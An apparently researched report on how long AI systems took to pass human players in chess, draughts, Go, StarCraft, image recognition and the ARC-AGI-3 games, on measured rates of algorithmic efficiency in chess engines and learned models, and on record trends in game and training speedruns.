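The chess record starts with a program by Bernstein from around 1957, apparently the first that could play a complete game. In an unsourced chart, the roboticist Hans Moravec rated a machine from that year at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses this figure for lack of a better one. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 Elo in about 1950, which would add seven years to the time AI took to cross the human range.

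AI Impacts dates the point when computers passed the best human chess players to 2006, nine years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue won that six-game match by 3½ to 2½, a year after an earlier version had lost 4 to 2, and such a narrow win doesn't prove that the winner is the stronger player. AI Impacts therefore looked for the first program with a higher rating than any human. That was Rybka 1.2, which the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated at 2902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. This comparison is also loose, because an Elo rating measures strength relative to other players in the same pool, and the association's computers and the human grandmasters were in different pools.

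The dates when draughts programs reached beginner level and passed the best human are both uncertain. Arthur Samuel showed a program on television in 1956, and part of the evidence that it played at beginner level is that IBM's share price rose after the company showed it to shareholders. By 1962 the program had beaten Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. So 1994 is the year a program was about as good as the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its own data somewhat unreliable, because most of it comes from Wikipedia articles that disagree with one another.

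The start date is least certain for Go. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but nobody seems to know how well it played. Early programs had no ratings because they did not enter human tournaments. The claim that they had passed beginners by 1987 is based on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. The end date has to be partly inferred. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. By October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, argues that if the May version would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that a program's advantage over its predecessor carries over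 to games against humans, but the margin is wide enough that 2017 seems reliable as the end date.

The StarCraft entry measures something different from the others. StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and command them in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts the count in 1998, when the game came out, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought a program could have beaten a new player from that year. The count ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. That is a high professional level, but below the world's best. The dates are 20 years apart, not the 21 that Korzekwa gives, and AlphaStar was playing StarCraft II, a sequel to the 1998 game.

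The timing was very different in image recognition, where programs took 3 years to go from untrained to trained human performance, after more than 14 years below that range. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, a program made five guesses about each picture and got credit if one was right. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task with no time limit, and their median error rate was 19 percent. A trained annotator, who had practised on a few hundred pictures, got 5.1 percent wrong. The program AlexNet beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and a Microsoft program beat the trained annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

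One likely reason for the difference is that the top of the human range in chess reflects lifelong training by many competitors, while the top in ImageNet reflects one person's practice. The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on where the thresholds are set. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, treats the same 5.1 percent error rate as average human performance and requires half that rate for superhuman performance. By its thresholds, programs reached beginner level in 2013, average level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017.

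### Whether later starts mean shorter crossings

In the table of games, the two crossings that began in the 1950s are longer than the two that began later. AI Impacts did not fit a line to these figures, so the arithmetic here is new and comes from no source. If Go starts in 1987 and StarCraft takes 20 years, the average start year is 1974.5 and the average crossing takes 34.25 years. The least-squares line through the four points is:

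years to cross = 34.25 − 0.53 × (start year − 1974.5)

Each later year of starting goes with a crossing about half a year shorter. (The line reaches zero around 2039, so it clearly can't hold for long.)

This result is fragile. Without StarCraft, where AlphaStar had not beaten the best humans, the slope is −0.43. If Zobrist's 1968 program already played like a beginner, Go took 49 years, as long as chess. With that start date, the three board games give a slope of +0.54, so *later* starts go with longer crossings.

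Even a clear trend toward shorter durations for later starts would not show that the work had sped up. If AI passes human players at a game in 2010 because that is when computers become fast enough, a team that started in 1960 takes 50 years, one that started in 1980 takes 30, and one that started in 2000 takes 10, even though the last team was no more productive than the first. For the same reason, a benchmark released later can have a shorter life without faster progress.

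A duration is an end date minus a start date, so a later start shortens it unless the end date also moves later. When both are plotted against start date, the slope for durations therefore equals the slope for end dates minus one. In the table, the end date gets later by about 0.47 years for each year the start gets later, so the slope for durations is about −0.53. It would be 0 if AI took equally long to pass human players in every game, and −1 if end dates were unrelated to start dates. The actual slope is about halfway between, and researchers becoming more productive could also produce it. Four games, each with its own difficulty, are too few to separate these explanations.

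The choice of examples can also produce a steep slope, as three victories from 2015 to 2018 show. Go took 49 years from the first serious attempt in 1968, and StarCraft took 20 years from 1998. For limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a first serious program that was playing by 1983 and an unbeatable one in 2015, a gap of 32 years. The slope of these durations against their starting years is −0.97. But the games were selected for their recent victories, so the end dates are at most three years apart and the slope was bound to come out near −1, as it would for any list of recent breakthroughs.

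A related problem, called censoring, is that games no program has yet mastered have no finishing times. AI Impacts published its figures in 2020, so they could not include a crossing longer than 22 years for a game first attempted in 1998.

### Why ratings rise in a line

AI may have passed human players in less time in some games because the work went faster, or because it started later, when computers were already faster. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how much of the progress in each game came from faster computers. In chess, the best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. It then rose to 3558 by July 2020, or 47 points a year. These are averages between a few dates, and the first rating is a guess, but chess programs seem to have improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the best humans.

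Computing power grew exponentially, doubling every 18 months at the pace Felten gives. Over those 49 years, that is nearly 33 doublings, which made computers about 7 billion times faster. At Grace's figure of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, hardware alone would have added between 980 and 1,960 of the roughly 2,100 points that programs gained, or from a little under half to over nine tenths of the total. Better methods would have supplied the rest. A team that started on chess in 1980 would have had the same hardware by 2006, so the start-date trap probably applies to chess to a large degree.

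Multiplying hardware speed by a given factor adds a fixed number of Elo points partly because of how classical chess programs work. They choose a move by looking ahead at possible replies, replies to those replies and so on, and each extra step multiplies the number of positions to examine. If the multiplier is 8, three doublings of speed let the program look one step further, whether it was already looking 5 steps ahead or 15. As long as each extra step adds a similar number of points, exponential growth in hardware speed produces linear growth in Elo ratings.

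The other part of the explanation is the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 43 points a year on an opponent who doesn't improve multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.28 each year, so the straight line in chess ratings represents exponential growth in those odds.

### Why AlphaGo looked like a leap

Match results give a different impression of progress than ratings do. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year on a champion whose strength stays the same, and the two play a five-game match each year with no draws. The program's chances of winning can be calculated from the Elo formula.

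| Time relative to parity | Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | −300 | 15% | 3% |
| 2 years before | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 year before | −100 | 36% | 25% |
| Parity | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | +100 | 64% | 75% |
| 2 years after | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| 3 years after | +300 | 85% | 97% |

The program improves by the same amount every year, but its chance of winning the match rises from 9 percent to 91 percent in four years. Spectators see even less of the gradual improvement, because a match result shows only who won, and organisers have little reason to hold a match while the program is sure to lose.

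In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Go programs had been getting stronger for years, and in January 2015 Grace published a chart of their ratings with the comment that they were "not yet superhuman, but getting close". People who followed only the matches saw humans win until they suddenly lost, but the chart gave its readers reason to expect such a result before long.

AlphaGo did more than continue the earlier trend. It was much stronger than previous Go programs, and it combined search with neural networks that learned from professional games and from games it played against itself. It also used far more hardware and data. Progress was still very fast the next year. Winning 89 games out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, so AlphaGo gained as much in five months of 2017 as chess programs, at their average pace, gained in over eight years. Given the long rise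 in ratings, AlphaGo's result was less surprising than it looked, but Go programs did improve unusually quickly at the end.

### Whether the matches were fair

The dates in the table also depend on the conditions of play. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no comparison between humans and machines in a game can be completely fair. Kasparov pointed out that humans feel fear and need rest, and complained that he had not been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games. Deep Blue's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected him to play, but none of the preparation aimed at him came up in the games.

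Fairness is a bigger problem in video games, where speed and access to information affect the result. When AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0, it could see the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from both players. A human has to move a camera to see different parts of the map. DeepMind then built a version that also had to move the camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match. Critics also objected that AlphaStar could control many units at once with inhuman efficiency. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with humans when it is limited to giving commands at human speed. Under stricter rules, the StarCraft crossing might not have ended in 2018.

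OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between teams of five, had similar advantages. It could read the health and attack strength of every visible unit at any moment, while a human had to click on each one. The early matches also used simplified rules, with fewer characters and without one powerful monster that teams often fight over. The program lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. It then won 99.4 percent of its games against the public over four days, but one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row.

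"Better than the best human" is a reasonable fixed standard only if the player and year are specified, because human players can improve by learning from programs. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the highest human chess rating on record (2882), called DeepMind's program AlphaZero his hero, and observers saw its influence in his play. AI Impacts suggests that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs. This makes little difference to the date when programs passed the best human, because Rybka's 2902 in 2006 was already above Carlsen's peak. Backgammon players also changed their opening moves after seeing the program TD-Gammon's choices in the early 1990s.

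### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Until recently, programs mastered games one at a time, with years of work or a great deal of practice on each. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games. For comparison, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs.

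The best model when ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, as rescored by ARC Prize in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* follows ARC Prize in attributing Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

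All of these scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, and Astra scored 99.9 percent. The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so the model can keep using its earlier work.

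This difference has a large effect on the score. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison combines the improvement between the two models with the effect of giving one of them a better memory.

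In July OpenAI argued for keeping a model's reasoning between moves, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The argument has some merit, since a human player doesn't forget a line of thought after every action. ARC Prize wants a common interface to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Whichever harness is fairer, the Standard scores are better for measuring progress since March, because the earlier records used the same harness.

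Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2 percent in the prize results of 4 December, according to a news report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last three Standard scores come from Faisal's report, published by a small technology site, so they deserve some caution. The 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. It is presumably a Provider Adapter score, because the list's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match their Provider Adapter scores. Fable 5.2 ranks ahead of GPT-6.2 on one harness and behind it on the other.

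Astra passed the typical human in a little over five months, whereas the line through the four crossings in the older games gives about seven years for a game first attempted in 2026. On the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who finished the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even systems that could solve the games to need many more actions than people.

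Percentage scores, like match results, can exaggerate a jump, but that probably doesn't fully explain this one. If the scores were expected results against an opponent, rising from 0.50 percent to 62.7 percent would take a gain of about 1,010 Elo points, which would have taken chess programs more than 20 years at their average pace. The conversion is only illustrative, because the levels of a game are not opponents and differ in difficulty.

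This result is still not equivalent to AI passing human players in older games. Astra had to match ordinary people playing a game for the first time, a much lower bar than beating Kasparov or Ke Jie. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that doing well on them is not human-level general intelligence. The five months also count only from the test's release, when the models already benefited from decades of research. If we count from 1951, when Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran, it took 75 years to build a system that could work out an unfamiliar game as efficiently as an ordinary person.

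## How much computing a fixed result needs in each year

The dates when AI passed human players reflect both better methods and faster computers. To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers choose a fixed result and measure how much computation it takes programs from different years to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, argued for this approach because rising scores are hard to interpret. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94 percent, and a gain in accuracy can't be converted into a gain in Elo points. The computing needed to reach a fixed result can be measured in the same unit for every task.

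Most studies report a halving time, which converts into a yearly factor like this:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

If the computing needed for a fixed result halves every 12 months, it falls by a factor of 2 each year. If it halves every 8 months, the yearly factor is 2.8, and if it halves every 24 months, the factor is 1.4.

### Old and new chess engines on equal hardware

Chess is the clearest case, because old engines still run and a match shows which of two engines is stronger. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a writer with the username hippke slowed down a modern engine, Stockfish 8, until it played no better than Kasparov. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already powerful enough for a task but the methods are missing. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines, with a limit on the number of positions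 it could examine. hippke then used old speed tests to find the year in which an ordinary computer could examine that many.

Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 PC from 1994 ran 70 million. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. So a 1994 desktop computer was already fast enough, but the software didn't exist yet. However, hippke gave the simulated old machines as much memory as modern ones, which makes this conclusion less certain.

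By hippke's estimate, modern methods have an advantage of two to three orders of magnitude in computing, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage is smaller on even older machines, since a very slow computer can't do much with any method. This suggests that no single number describes how much better the new methods are.

Paul Christiano described the problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that addressed it. Newer engines were designed for stronger play and more powerful computers than older ones were. He therefore wanted to test how much computing power each engine needs to match the other. Suppose the new engine can match the old one with 1 percent of the old computer's power, but the old engine would need 10,000 modern computers to match the new one running on one. Methods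 have then improved 100-fold by the old standard and 10,000-fold by the new one. The smaller number measures how much better programmers have become at their earlier task, while the larger one also includes their adaptation to bigger machines.

The two numbers differ because extra computing has diminishing returns. In the discussion under Christiano's post, hippke wrote that a doubling adds about 300 Elo points for an engine with very little computing, but only about 30 after some ten further doublings. An old engine that has to reach a modern rating gains its last points in the range where each doubling adds little.

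The second half of the test was hard to run. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke matched the 1990s engine Rebel 6 against a then-current Stockfish overnight, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. That result doesn't show whether Rebel was slightly or far too weak to score. From the engines' ratings, hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games.

Comparing versions closer in age gave hippke a usable result. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well (hippke's range is 30 to 35). The computing needed therefore halved five times in eight years, or once every 19 months, which is a factor of about 1.5 a year. Over the same period, good processors for under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, a factor of 1.3 a year. Software improved faster than hardware here, at least in the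 very short games that hippke had time to test.

Converting ratings into computing at a fixed rate, without playing matches, gives about the right order of magnitude but little more precision. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses this method for Stockfish, with a constant that makes each doubling of computing equal to 99 Elo points. One rating list puts Stockfish 13 ahead of Stockfish 3 by 379 points, and the Stockfish team's own tests put it ahead by 631. At 99 points per doubling, those leads correspond to 14 and 83 times as much computing. The 32 times measured in matches lies between them.

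*Estimating Idea Production* also shows that Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The average of 1.5 a year therefore includes at least one large jump. Training the network also took computing, which a test leaves out if it counts only the computing used during a game. Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure, anything that engines had gained from computations too large to run in the old period.

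Researchers have swapped old and new versions of other software in the same way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Between about 2001 and 2020, solvers for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, became 9 times faster on the same hardware. Solvers for the harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, became 50 times faster. Hardware improved about 20-fold over those years.

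Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, similarly found that better methods produced gains 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. She suggested treating her estimates as optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems where progress is fast. A later survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, also described by Ho and Besiroglu, supports that caution. On moderately large problems, only 30 to 43 percent of the families improved faster than hardware, and many did not improve at all.

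### Training costs since 2012

For a chess engine, the computing needed is the amount it uses to choose moves. A system that learns from examples also needs a large amount for training, which is what most studies of learned systems measure.

Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, as their fixed result. The copy they trained had the right answer among its five guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet pictures. They then trained later networks from published code and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to first match that accuracy. GoogleNet needed 4.3 times less computing than AlexNet, and in 2019 EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less. GoogleNet made 11 times fewer passes through the pictures than AlexNet, though each pass took more than twice as much computing. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes, and each took half as much computing.

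A 44-fold reduction in computing over seven years means that the amount needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, would give an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The 44-fold saving depends on some small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks were adjusted during training, which often made the measured saving two to four times larger with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

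The rate of improvement also depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains on other tasks. In machine translation, a system from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computing, a factor of 3.9 a year. In Go, AlphaZero reached the level of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with 8 times less computing. Using the same method throughout, they found yearly factors from 1.7 to 8.

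Later studies used statistics instead of retraining models. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) collected 124 published image-recognition models with their accuracy, their year, and the computing and data used to train them. They fitted a formula in which year, computing and data all raise accuracy, then used it to calculate how much extra computing would match the gain from one more year of better methods. They estimated that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.95 months. This approach has the advantage of using each model at the size its makers intended, but the data are much noisier.

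Ho and Besiroglu did the same for language models, using 231 of them from 2012 to 2023. Their measure was how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They started from a known regularity, called a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its size *N* and the amount of text *D* it trains on:

error = A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. To account for better methods, the model makes each unit of *N* and *D* count for a fixed percentage more every year. Training computing is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates add. For example, if methods doubled the value of size every 24 months and the value of data every 12, the computing needed would halve every 8 months. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months.

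| Fixed result | Years | Halving time (months) | 95% confidence interval | Yearly factor, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at Stockfish 13's level (hippke) | 2013–2021 | 19 | none given | 1.5 |
| AlexNet's accuracy (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 16 | none given | 1.7 |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | from 2012 | 8.95 | 3.55 to 25.40 | 2.5 (1.4 to 10.4) |
| Text prediction, preferred formula (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
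| Text prediction, ten best formulas (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |

The central estimates of 8 or 9 months are close to each other, but people often quote them without their intervals, which are wide. The image data are also compatible with a halving every two years, and the text data are compatible with a halving every six weeks if one doesn't commit to a single formula.

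Small differences in halving time become very large over a decade. Ho and Besiroglu's best-known estimate is that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. (Some later accounts date this to 2012–2023, which would make the yearly rate slower.) Over nine years, their preferred halving time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the interval around that halving time give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and point out that no later model in their data matches an earlier one using even 10,000 times less computing.

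### Is the yearly rate constant?

These studies can't show that the computing needed for a fixed result falls at a steady rate, because their formulas assume it does. Erdil and Besiroglu say they chose a constant rate because they had too few models for each year to estimate anything more flexible. Ho and Besiroglu looked for a change of pace by splitting their data at each year from 2016 to 2020. The halving time was always shorter after the split, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they warn that they could easily miss a modest speed-up with their data.

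The choice of standard can matter more than the choice of years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times for different levels of accuracy, this time measuring accuracy by only a model's single best guess.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

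The last row's 250,000-fold yearly drop overstates how quickly the computing needed for image recognition fell. The figure is so large because 88 percent was about the best that any model could do, and early designs might have needed almost unlimited computing to get there. Rebel 6 had the same problem against Stockfish. Better methods seem to have contributed little when the standard is easy enough that early systems could have reached it with a somewhat larger computer, but they get nearly all the credit when it is so hard that computing alone would never have been sufficient.

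### Gains that depend on the size of the computer

If better methods help equally at every scale, small research groups should be able to reproduce a 22,000-fold gain on a small budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this and found a gain of less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various innovations of the period and measured how much computing each one saved. Most reduced the computing needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped, so a model with all the changes achieved a 7.9-fold gain over an older kind of network, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate effects. The researchers then searched the literature for innovations they hadn't tested and estimated that these added less than another factor of ten.

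They attribute the missing gain to two innovations that help much more when training uses more computing. The more important is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach an easy level of text prediction, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a harder level, and at the computing budgets of 2017 it would have needed about 77 times as much. The other innovation is a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text, which also saves more as budgets grow.

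With 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the budgeting rule a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, they give about 1,300, or 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The reconstruction is a long extrapolation, because the models in these experiments had at most 29 million adjustable numbers and frontier training runs were vastly larger. The reconstructed gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. Still, the experiments are direct evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The earlier statistical studies could not separate this effect from the passage of time.

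A yearly rate of efficiency improvement can therefore reflect growth in computing rather than new ideas. Suppose an innovation from 2017 saves twice as much with every tenfold increase in computing, and nobody discovers anything afterwards. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. An observer who compares frontier models with the pre-2017 design would see efficiency double every 20 months until training compute stopped growing. A laboratory whose training compute stayed small would not see this doubling, and neither would an observer who used the 2017 design as the baseline.

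The formula for calendar time earlier in this report adds halvings of the computing a result needs to doublings of budget, which assumes that each can continue without the other. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, freezing budgets would also remove much of the fall in computing needed, and the wait for a new result would grow by more than the formula implies.

### Catching up and getting there first

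All the rates so far describe how quickly others reduce the computing needed for a result after someone first reaches it. Hernandez and Brown say they waited until someone had demonstrated a capability before they measured progress toward it.

An informal analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached a given score shrank. At the typical score level, the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average over all levels gave a factor of nearly 60. These figures are far above Ho and Besiroglu's 2.7, partly because they include improvements made after a model's main training, which the older study left out. They are also very unstable, with a factor of about 2 a year for one score level and about 30,000 for another.

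Such figures may overstate the improvement in methods, for three reasons. Developers tune later models to well-known benchmarks. They can also train a small model on text written by a large one, and the small model's figure then omits the computing used to train the large one. Many recent models also reason at length when answering a question, which shifts some of the computing from training to use, where it isn't counted.

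Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) took a more systematic approach and got a less dramatic result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. They describe their estimate of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

None of these rates is enough to predict when a result will first be achieved. Suppose that Ho and Besiroglu's halving time of 8.4 months holds and that the computing used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, roughly its pace in the years that study covers. The formula for calendar time then gives 2.9 years to a result that needs 1,000 times the computing of today's largest run, and 5.8 years to one that needs a million times as much. The computing needed for an old result is known because somebody has already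 achieved it, but for a new result it is unknown, often by more than a factor of 1,000, and a better estimate of the halving time doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Existing methods also can't reach some results, no matter how much computing they use. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of the Go program KataGo, which can run on one processor core, barely searching ahead, and still play at a level that older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters of computers. Before neural networks, measuring how quickly the computing needed for beginner-level play was falling would have helped very little in predicting when a program would play like KataGo.

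Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, bases a model of AI research on the distinction between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without additional chips or people. In his model it can only if both improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. If greater efficiency makes it possible to run a million copies of a system that can't design an experiment, humans still have to do the design, while a system that can do every task does little if there is only enough computing for a few copies.

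Tadepalli starts from the cost of running a model, not training it, because the number of copies depends on the running cost. His main source uses the prices of openly available models to estimate that the computing needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year. Because that estimate covers few models and a short period, he combines it with three estimates based on training and arrives at 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His central estimate almost exactly matches what Erdil and Besiroglu found for images, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because he included training estimates like theirs in his calculation.

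Tadepalli finds that progress in efficiency is more likely than progress in capability to be the bottleneck. Acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, but he says this is not a probability because it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and it occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together would.

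His calculation also relates the rate to research effort. Research staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, so efficiency has doubled only slightly more often than research effort. A forecast that the computing needed for a fixed result will keep falling 2.5-fold a year therefore assumes that companies will keep more than doubling their research staff every year, or that AI systems will do the work additional staff would have done.

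## Speedrun records in video games and in training language models

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a fixed task in the shortest time under agreed rules. Video-game players have competed this way for years, and since 2024 programmers have done the same with training a small language model. Speedruns are useful here because the task doesn't change, every record has a date, and the score is a time. In a training speedrun, it is the machine time needed to reach the result. Speedruns also produce many records. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) reported that even the most popular AI benchmarks had only about 15 improvements each, while many games had 50 or more.

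### How game records fall

Erdil and Sevilla started from the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, a site that keeps the records. A category is one game with one set of rules, and they kept every category with at least 50 world records by October 2022. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. Each new record tended to improve on the last by a smaller percentage, and that percentage shrank as a power of the number of records so far. For one category, their formula is:

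log log(Rₜ ÷ Rₜ₊₁) = α + β × log(t) + ε

Here Rₜ is the record time after *t* records and Rₜ₊₁ is the next one, so the inner logarithm is roughly the percentage improvement. α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random variation. The second logarithm turns the power law into a straight line. Each category has its own α and β, but the model treats them as draws from bell curves shared by all categories, so records in other categories help estimate the values for a category with few records.

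Across the first 50 records of each category, α averaged −2.484 and β averaged −0.934. With those values, the median first improvement cuts the record time by about 8 percent, the tenth by about 1 percent, and the fortieth by less than 0.3 percent.

If β were exactly −1, the record would fall by the same percentage each time the number of records doubled. If every improvement had the median size, the fall would be about 6 percent between the 10th record and the 20th, and another 6 percent between the 20th and the 40th. The record levels off at a time above zero if β is below −1, and keeps falling toward zero if β is above −1. The estimate is too close to −1 to tell which happens in the typical game.

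To forecast a record on a given date, one also needs to know when the next one will come. Erdil and Sevilla use a separate formula for this:

log(Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ) = ζ + γ × t + ε

Tₜ is the date of the *t*-th record, ζ sets the length of the first gap, and γ sets how fast the gaps grow. If the estimated γ is negative, the formula implies that records will come faster and faster without limit. In that case, the forecast instead uses gaps drawn at random from past ones.

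If players made random attempts at a constant rate, the gaps between records would grow quickly. It takes about 10 attempts to beat a run in the top 10 percent, and about 20 to beat one in the top 5 percent. Erdil and Sevilla prove that, under this assumption, the gaps grow about 2.7-fold with each record. In the real data, the gaps stay constant or lengthen slowly, presumably because players learn from earlier runs or make more attempts.

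Because the gaps between records are steady but the improvements shrink, a game's record does not fall by a constant percentage each year. The decline follows a regular pattern from one record to the next, but it slows over time. If records arrive at an even pace and β is −1, a cut that took one year takes two years the next time and four the time after that.

| What the model had to predict | Error if one predicts no change | Error of the record model |
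|---|---|---|
| Size of the next improvement, with large misses weighted heavily | 3.332% | 3.203% |
| Size of the next improvement, plain average | 0.768% | 0.591% |
| World record eight weeks ahead | 3.99% | 3.17% |

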